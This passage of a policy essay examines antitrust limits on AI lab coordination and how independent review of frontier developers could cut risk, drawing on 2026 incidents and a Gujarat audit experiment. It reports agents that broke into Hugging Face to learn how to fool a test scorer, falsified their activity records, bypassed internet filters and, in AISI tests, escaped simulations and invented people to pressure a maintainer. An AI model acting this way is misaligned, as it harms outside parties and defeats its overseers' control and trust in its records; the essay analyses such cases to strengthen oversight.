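Companies worried about antitrust law well before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that regulators would investigate joint safety work, and quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on which kinds it could do. In 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) replied in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent one.

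PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted the request for a waiver, questioning whether it would strengthen the largest firms. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson spoke of "moat-digging", meaning building barriers that keep competitors out. OpenAI, one of the companies that would benefit from a waiver, believes it doesn't need one.

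The disagreement may be partly about what the waiver would cover. PYMNTS describes a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety measures, whereas Miller describes permission to discuss joint limits on pace. OpenAI's position is easy to defend for tests and warnings, which are mostly lawful already, but much harder to defend for limits on training, given how the Supreme Court treated the engineers. A waiver for safety standards alone would therefore change little, while one that covered pace would permit the kind of agreement that the law most strongly discourages.

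Existing protections from antitrust liability offer only limited help. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research project can limit the damages they would owe if they lost an antitrust case, and a court must weigh the project's benefits. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. It generally doesn't cover an agreement that stops members from doing other research of their own, and an agreement to limit training would be close to that.

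The Justice Department has offered guidance and has a long-standing procedure for giving it. A company can describe a plan, and the department will say in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue. This is quicker than passing a law, but the letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and those who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their losses.

Congress has also written stricter waivers before. The Defense Production Act lets competitors make government-sponsored voluntary agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying these out. A federal employee must attend the meetings, someone must keep a transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is doubtful whether a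 slowdown in AI would qualify, since the Act is mostly meant to increase the supply of things the country needs. But these conditions would address part of the critics' objection, because companies would find it harder to collude with an official present and a transcript of the meeting.

### When caution costs a company its place

The best argument for coordination is that a company that is careful on its own loses ground to its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its pledge to pause. A simple example shows how the argument works and why it shouldn't reassure a regulator much.

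Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, has one competitor, Birch. If they develop models at the same speed, each earns $10 billion a year. If one slows down alone, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $16 billion. Each company that races also adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost Alder and Birch $100 billion each, which reduces each company's expected profit by $2 billion. The table shows the resulting expected profits in billions of dollars.

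| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 2, Birch 14 |
| Alder races | Alder 14, Birch 2 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

Alder earns more by racing whether Birch slows down (14 instead of 10) or races (6 instead of 2). Birch is in the same position, so both race and earn 6, although both would rather slow down and earn 10. An agreement to slow down would make them better off and spare everyone else a 4% chance of an accident.

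Now suppose that the models are harmless. If both companies slow down, they earn $12 billion each, because they spend less on training and their customers have less choice. Each would still earn more by racing, $16 billion instead of $12 billion if the other slows down and $10 billion instead of $4 billion if the other races, so they again need an agreement. This time the agreement harms the public. Alder and Birch want to sign whether or not the models are dangerous, and they may sincerely believe in the danger either way, so a regulator would need separate evidence of it before allowing them to sign.

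The strength of the defence also depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Some companies have delayed training without an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. In November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from that month to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by then. A company near the front can evidently accept a delay of weeks, but neither case is evidence that it could accept falling behind by the year or two that Amodei has in mind.

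Amodei says that competition sometimes rewards caution. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible because good engineers are scarce. Pressure from recruiting probably works better for getting companies to publish risk reports than for getting them to slow down, since many of the same engineers also want to work on the most capable models.

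### What would help sincere incumbents

Some of these proposals would favour the leading companies even if everyone cared only about safety. The clearest case is a limit on pace that depends on where each company starts. Suppose every developer may increase the computing power it uses for training by half each year. A leader using 100 units goes to 150, and a follower using 10 goes to 15. The leader stays ten times as large for as long as the rule lasts, however careful the follower is. Amodei's fifth principle avoids this because it ties the safeguards to what a model can do, so a follower with good safeguards could overtake a leader with poor ones.

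A limit that applied only at the frontier would help the followers for a while. If open-weight models are four months behind, and the leaders slow to half speed while other developers keep their current pace, the open models would catch up in eight months. It might take longer, since some developers learn from the leaders' models. Once the open models reach the frontier, the same limit would apply to them. The limit could therefore narrow the gap between leaders and followers but make it harder for a follower to move ahead.

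Shared information is a subtler problem. The body Hassabis proposes would usually know about a frontier release some weeks in advance. If the companies' representatives on its board knew too, each company could work out when it was safe to delay a launch or keep a price high, without discussing it with the others. An evaluator who worked inside several competing companies could pass on the same information by accident. This would be easy to remedy, since the body's staff could keep schedules from the board and evaluators could work for one developer at a time.

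How the companies share the cost could also matter. If the body has six members and costs $200 million a year, equal shares would be about $33 million each, a third of the revenue of a newcomer that takes in $100 million. If members instead pay in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue is $200 billion, the newcomer would owe $100,000.

Hassabis also says that being designated a Frontier Lab would carry significant prestige. He means this as an incentive to take part. But if buyers treated the title as a sign of quality, small developers could lose customers despite their exemption, as they could with audits. The body could avoid this by testing any developer that asked.

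Embedded evaluators look much less likely to entrench anyone, as long as only frontier companies have to admit them. They would let outsiders see what a developer's staff do with a model that nobody else can use, and this exclusive access is the advantage that Howard worries about most. Publishing reports of serious incidents would, if anything, help competitors, who could learn from the leaders' mistakes.

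The waiting period would directly reduce the time leading companies could use their newest models to build the next ones. If a company finished a new model every 120 days and had to wait 90 days before using it this way, it would have the model's help for only 30 days of each cycle. Anthropic's own trial has a much shorter wait of 14 days, which would leave 106 days. Companies further back would lose less time, because their models would seldom be capable enough to trigger the wait.

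## The case that independent review reduces risk and divides power

Critics of review bodies tend to compare them with an open market in which many developers compete. Defenders compare them with a company whose executives answer to nobody about safety, and review looks much better on that comparison. Their argument has four steps:

1. Without review, a developer's executives decide alone whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release.
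2. A reviewer who can see the evidence and speak up adds a second decision-maker.
3. Reviewers catch errors that the developer missed or would have hidden.
4. Review can therefore lower risk and disperse control at the same time.

Outside investigators and government testers produced useful evidence for the third step in 2026. The second step is less certain because most of them had no power to make decisions, although they could give their views.

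### How much a second look could help

Suppose that developers build 100 models with a serious flaw over several years, and their own checks miss 20 of them. Outside reviewers find the flaw in half of those 20, and developers act on 60% of the warnings. Review then stops six dangerous models, so 14 get through instead of 20. In general, the number that review stops is

*B* = *M* × (1 − *r*) × *a*

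where *M* is the number of flawed models that developers miss, *r* is the share of those that reviewers miss too, and *a* is the share of warnings that developers act on.

Reviewers who rely on the developer's data and tools will tend to share its blind spots, which raises *r*. A veto brings *a* close to 1, while an adviser whom management can ignore might have very little effect. Advisers still have some influence if they can publish their findings, but only a veto makes a reviewer a second decision-maker in a strong sense.

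Review can also backfire. Schuett and colleagues worried that other teams may check less carefully if they count on the reviewers. In the example, if developers' own checks missed 29 flawed models instead of 20, slightly more than 20 would get through even with the review.

A reviewer with a veto can misuse it, too. Third Way, an American think tank, wants mandatory independent review before release, but warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. An official who blocked a careful company's model but approved a careless ally's might leave the public worse off than if there were no review.

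### Who decided before the break-in

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing them on computer security problems.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the kind of test that later led to the break-in. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and tightened access, and security tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling incidents had not yet realized that the agents were cooperating. Axios reported on these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks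 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were involved.

The first step of the defence therefore gives companies a little too much credit. On 27 June no executive weighed the danger and chose to go on. Staff on call judged a single alarm, apparently without connecting it to what another team had seen in May. An outside reviewer might have made the connection, but only with access to internal alarms, which testers of finished models don't usually get. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit permanently would be better placed to make it. It was the victim of the attack who told the public about it in July.

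### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its agents had behaved. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. The assessment resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had done and the reasoning they had written out. METR took no payment, though the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

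One of the investigators' most useful findings was a gap in their own evidence. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They found the writer for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators estimated that the final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board during the week in question.

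The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, and this changed the findings. They found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. This matters a great deal for review because reviewers depend on those records.

The investigation added to the public account in other ways:

- About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), this made the incident much larger than people had believed.
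- The agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's description of the break-in says that they thought Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions.
- A handful of agents briefly considered warning a human, and none of those did.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two reports. OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The investigators' 91-page report at least described those instructions, which were to solve each task only in the intended way.

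This evidence supports the claim that outsiders catch problems developers miss, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they catch problems developers would have hidden. OpenAI supplied the data and kept inviting the investigators back when they asked for more. The most embarrassing facts about its staff, such as the decision on 27 June, come from OpenAI's own report.

The outside investigators could hardly have found those facts, because the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI mostly concerned the agents' behaviour. The questions didn't cover how training had produced that behaviour, how much damage the agents had done, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the planned fixes would help. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or take data directly from the company's systems. They also couldn't check OpenAI's report,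 because they didn't see it before it came out.

The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. Reviewers who use a developer's model to investigate that developer's models probably have a higher *r* than they realise.

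OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct excerpts of agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but add in a footnote that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by knowing that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future.

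A reviewer with no legal right of access can soften a report without being asked to. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing to disclose dangerous behaviour, and that requiring independent evaluation would also help insurers price the risk. METR has described a fuller inquiry that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

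### What British testers found, and what they set off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. In July 2026 its staff gave seven models a security exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

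AISI discovered this in its own tests, and the developers had not published it first. AISI's staff had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. If AISI had not been testing the models, the first outsiders to find out might have been people an agent had deceived.

But AISI had also helped to cause the incident. To see the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising given this set-up.

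The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says several cases came close to causing it. It has since tightened its controls and planned for METR to review what happened.

The formula for *B* leaves out accidents caused by the testing itself. Every tester who runs powerful models with the safeguards off adds a place where an accident can start, so ten mediocre testers could be worse than two good ones.

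AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra better shows the value of a second tester. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from a different simulation had suggested the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in that simulation, Astra triggered 34 serious warnings over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

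Both results can be right, since a model may behave better on ordinary workplace tasks and worse when its job is hacking. But anyone who saw only one would have been misled about the model. A second tester with different methods is therefore useful even if the developer is honest. AISI had no power to stop the release, though, and some of its results on Astra were already public in early September, when OpenAI began the rollout.

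### When caution costs the company

Internal review looks more credible when it loses the company money. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Nobody has reported harm to anyone outside the company, so this is probably the year's clearest case of a developer's own tests stopping a product in time.

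Developers also interrupted their training several times in 2026:

- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
- In August it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).
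- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities, so its caution interrupted some independent review.
- In September OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced this to an agent that had got round an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

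OpenAI's reviewers also added to the work required to release its products. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its critical level for cybersecurity, the company had to guard against misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, both during development and before deployment.

Liability, reputation and political pressure could also explain what happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and a lawyer would have wanted to stop the model responsible whatever the safety staff thought. The company may also have worried about its reputation, because businesses won't want to give an agent access to their systems if it ignores its limits. Axios reported in July that officials had already intervened twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over GPT-5.6. A company that expected a third intervention might well have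 preferred to act first.

The timing gives these explanations some support. OpenAI let a test continue on 27 June, when only its staff knew about the alarm, and stopped the whole model on 25 July, when the break-in was public knowledge. But by then it had far stronger evidence of danger, so we can't tell from the timing whether the publicity or the evidence explains the different responses.

OpenAI's decision to skip GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by publicity alone, since the model had caused no known scandal and the news came out through a newspaper. Still, OpenAI had started to roll out GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and skipping an update presumably hurt it much less than cancelling a flagship model would have.

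These explanations may also work together. Executives learn from tests that a model is dangerous, and fear of lawsuits or regulators gives them a reason to care. In the formula, outside pressure raises *a*. Even excellent reviewers would stop nothing if *a* fell to zero, and without tests, frightened executives wouldn't know which models to stop. This makes it very hard to say how much credit review deserves.

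None of these decisions divided power much, whatever the motives behind them. As far as the public knows, management chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and could choose to release it. If OpenAI's staff have kept using the model, access to it is more concentrated than it would be if OpenAI had released it. The pauses at least kept insiders, as well as outsiders, from building on some of the companies' strongest models for a few weeks.

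### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike most AI reviewers, the Oversight Board can overrule the company that set it up, Meta. Yoshino and Lemos, the two board members who criticised the opacity of Anthropic's trust, say the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether a post should stay up or come down. It has also made more than 300 policy recommendations, which Meta may reject. By the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them, wholly or in part. Yoshino and Lemos describe the board as "far from perfect".

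This is decent evidence that the second step of the defence can work. A large company gave outsiders the final say over some of its decisions and has kept the arrangement for years. It also published the outsiders' reasons, so users and academics can dispute them.

The binding part of the board's work is very small, however. The board published its first decisions in January 2021, so 200 decisions come to about three a month, for platforms that billions of people use. Each decision applies only to particular posts and sometimes to identical copies. The board can't order Meta to change its rules, recommendation algorithms or products.

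Its recommendations reach further, but the three-quarters figure may overstate their effect. "In part" could mean that Meta adopted only the easy half of a proposal, and Meta may have been planning some of the changes anyway. A simple count also gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a new policy on elections.

In January 2025 Meta changed its moderation policies much more than any single board recommendation had, and it didn't need the board's consent to do so. It announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and said its automated systems would stop looking for less serious violations.

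Meta's Oversight Board at first welcomed the news that the company would revise its approach to fact-checking. But in April 2025, in its first decisions to take account of the new policies, the board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, with no public sign that it had first examined their effects on human rights. It called on Meta to assess those effects.

The board therefore divides power over individual posts but can only advise on the rules. A developer could set up something similar for AI, with outsiders making binding decisions about individual customers' access to a restricted model while management still decided which models to build. That would protect some customers from unfair refusals but do almost nothing about the risks that worry people most.

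### What nobody has measured

Nobody has compared AI developers that had outside review with similar developers that didn't. Such a comparison would be hard because there are few frontier developers, they differ in many ways, and most now let outsiders test their models. A government could learn more by introducing a review requirement in stages and comparing incidents before and after, but serious incidents are rare enough that the answer might take years.

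Reviewers are easier to test on planted flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. All three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A test of one model with four teams is weak evidence of how often reviewers succeed, but it suggests that *r* depends heavily on access. That is a reason to discount reviews by outsiders who could only send a model questions.

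Much of the other evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the conclusions. The Oversight Board counts its own successes, and developers choose which of their test results to publish. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, the company added a fuller account of the limits of its safety tests. It included a warning, missing from the first version, that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves some credit for adding this.

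The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only those that someone made public. If a reviewer quietly persuades a developer to fix a model, the success usually leaves no public record, which makes review look less useful than it is. Review could just as easily look more useful than it is, because developers that refuse it are missing from the sample. METR's report exists because OpenAI agreed to let investigators in, and a developer that refused would leave no report to study. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, even OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what its agents had done.

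## What separates an independent body from a captured one

METR's investigators could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI kept the right to cut material from what they published. Better design could make reviewers more independent of the companies they review, but it would not necessarily make them fair to those companies' competitors, so a review body has to be tested separately for independence and fairness.

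### Independence and neutrality

A review body is independent if the organisation under review can't reward or punish it for its findings. It is neutral if two developers whose models pose the same risk have about the same chance of approval, at a cost roughly proportional to their means.

An independent body can still fail to be neutral between developers. Suppose a state endows a panel of scientists for 20 years. No company appoints or pays any of them, and they can block the release of any model. To prevent misuse, they require every developer to be able to cut off an abusive user within an hour. Alder, the invented developer from earlier, runs its model on its own computers, so it can comply in an afternoon. A university group has published the weights of a much weaker model, which identifies crop diseases and does little else. The group can't cut anyone off, because users run the model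 themselves. The rule therefore bans a harmless competitor to Alder, even though the panel has no ties to the company.

The rule would be easier to defend if the open model were dangerous, since nobody could recall it once it was released. A neutral panel can treat developers differently, but only to the extent that their models differ in risk. The panel could fix its mistake by applying the rule only to models above some level of capability.

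Most advice on designing review bodies is about independence. Schuett and colleagues sort the decisions a company must make about an ethics board into five: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They ask how each affects the board's ability to reduce risk. Yoshino and Lemos give a minimum list for bodies that oversee AI companies:

- funding that the company cannot take back
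- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

The scientists on the imaginary panel could meet every item on that list and still write a rule that only Alder could follow.

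### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the design of a review system affects how reviewers behave comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

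Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that met their criteria for this type of audit. They chose 233 at random for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

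- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

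Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat the measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

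The reform cut false passes by about 80%, though auditors in the reformed system still placed suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system, mostly because they put less into the water. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless pollution was far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an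 honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raise the estimate, which falls to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which parts caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors whom nobody checked could have pocketed the extra money. The experiment is therefore not evidence that one part alone, such as the central pool, would work.

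### What carries over to AI audits

The failure of Gujarat's old audit system is the finding that applies best to AI. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is in the same position as Gujarat's plants were, and the auditor has the same reason to please its client. Certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of being struck off did not prevent widespread false reporting there. AI evaluators may have more to lose, since there are few of them and a scandal could ruin one. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

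Repeat measurement is harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two technicians with the same equipment should get roughly the same reading. There is no agreed unit for a model's willingness to deceive people, and two good evaluators can disagree about it in good faith. A bonus for matching a second evaluator might do harm, because evaluators would run the tests they expected their colleagues to run and skip unusual tests that might reveal a new danger. Planting flaws in some models and paying evaluators for finding them would probably work better.

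Random assignment also works less well with a handful of evaluators than with the 42 audit firms in Gujarat's first year. A new evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

Above all, Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters. Making an AI audit more accurate may change nothing if nobody can act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

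The experiment provides little evidence about neutrality. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they never had to decide how large and small plants should share the cost.

### Choosing, keeping and paying reviewers

A company that appoints its own reviewers can choose people who already agree with it. It can reduce this problem by leaving the first appointments to a separate selection committee and letting the members choose their successors, but members may then go on choosing people like themselves for decades.

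Conti and Seele (2023), in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, propose choosing the members of AI ethics boards by lot. Their "qualified informed lottery" combines a random draw with public deliberation like that of citizens' assemblies. They hope to curb the industry's influence and give the board more legitimacy than a hand-picked panel of experts would have.

Choosing members by lottery makes it hard for a company to pack a board, provided the pool is fair. Suppose a company has friends among 20 of the 200 people who qualify for a nine-member board. A random draw will give those friends a majority less than once in a thousand times. But if the company can shape the rules on who qualifies so that half the pool are its friends, they will have a majority half the time. A lottery may also select nobody who understands the models, which is presumably why Conti and Seele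 want the candidates to be qualified.

Reviewers who reach unwelcome conclusions are safer if they can be removed only for cause. Without that protection, a company can appoint a good board and then dismiss its members one at a time. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that AI companies' in-house teams for the public good will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Nossel (2026) takes the title of *Tying Tech to the Mast* from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before he heard the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Similarly, a company that gives up the power to dismiss its reviewers at will restricts itself in advance because it expects to be tempted later.

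The leaders of American federal agencies no longer have this protection. The Supreme Court ruled in a case about the Federal Trade Commission that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, overturning a precedent from 1935. Freedman concludes in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that the government should insulate fact-finding from politics instead of trying to insulate political decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a set of competing private testers would measure what models can do, and elected officials would decide how to respond.

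Separating measurement from decisions is a good idea, but it doesn't remove the politics. In Freedman's plan, a tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation, and whoever makes that judgement could use it against a tester with inconvenient results. Freedman also has a stake in the plan, since he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification.

A company can put as much pressure on reviewers by controlling their funding as by threatening to dismiss them. Reviewers who have to ask the company for money each year may soften a report in the month before the budget meeting. Meta reduced this problem by funding its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, but the money eventually runs out, and members might become more agreeable as renewal approaches. A statutory levy on the whole industry would be safer, as long as legislators didn't cut it whenever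 the industry complained.

### What reviewers may examine and decide

A narrow remit can keep even independent reviewers away from the worst problems. The seven questions METR agreed with OpenAI left out how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That will depend largely on whether the evaluators can change their questions. A duty to act also matters, because reviewers who can choose their cases may avoid the difficult ones.

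Remits can also be narrow across a whole industry. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote notes that the reviews companies propose mostly concern catastrophic risks and could miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

Reviewers also need a standard that the company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law, which works fairly well for deciding whether a post should stay up but helps much less in deciding how good a model may be at finding flaws in software. Anthropic has published a constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Yoshino and Lemos report that Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, objects that this document has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights.

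Binding powers stop management from ignoring the reviewers' decisions. The strength of these powers depends on their legal form. If a company signs a contract to obey its review board and then breaks it, a court will often order the company to pay compensation rather than to obey. A special class of shares, or a clause in the company's charter, usually gives reviewers a stronger claim.

Powers are of little use to reviewers who don't know what is happening. In both the 737 MAX case and the OpenAI break-in, reviewers lacked a critical fact that someone else had. A right of access should therefore cover internal alarms, incident logs and staff as well as finished models. In *Send Them In*, Leicht wants the US government to secure outside evaluators' access to frontier developers, both to investigate incidents and to oversee safety practices before anything goes wrong. An evaluator with government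 backing would worry less about offending the developer.

### Reasons, dissent and appeal

Favouritism is easier to detect when a board publishes its reasons. If it blocks one developer's model and approves another's, outsiders can compare the two explanations. Yoshino and Lemos add that published decisions create precedents, which should especially help new entrants, since a start-up can read why earlier models failed before it spends money on its own model.

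Reviewers may also depend on employees who are afraid to speak. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. An ethics board could act as a trusted contact, pass the case to the directors and advise the engineer on legal protection. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, the engineer could talk to it without making dangerous details public. Schuett and colleagues think this role is promising but could easily make things worse. A board might, for example, promise confidentiality and then let the engineer's name slip.

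Reviewers also need protection from one another. A board that publishes only its majority's view can hide that its sole security expert disagreed. Publishing dissenting opinions, as many courts do, would let the public know.

A right of appeal protects developers from reviewers' mistakes and grudges. Without one, a small company that loses its case can only try to persuade the people who ruled against it. But appeals can favour the developers with the most lawyers. If a model stays on the market during an appeal, a large developer might sell it for a year while the case drags on, but a start-up that has to stop selling might run out of money. A strict deadline of perhaps 30 days would help with both problems.

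### Being fair to rivals

Features that make a body neutral have to be added separately, and each can go wrong.

Scaling review requirements keeps them from overburdening small developers. This works best if the depth of the examination depends on the model's risk and the fee depends on the developer's revenue. Illinois exempts a laboratory that has a dangerous model but no sales. Under this approach, the laboratory would get a full examination at a fee it could afford.

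With several auditors, a developer who falls out with one can go to another, and developers wait less for an audit. But if developers choose their auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient, as they did in Gujarat. A public body could avoid this by assigning the audits and giving more of them to auditors who had proved accurate.

Public test suites let an entrant find out cheaply whether its model would pass. If the leading companies help write secret tests, their staff know things about the tests that outsiders don't. But developers can train for a public test, which is why Hassabis wants secret ones. A body could publish practice tests and use new questions of the same kind in the real one.

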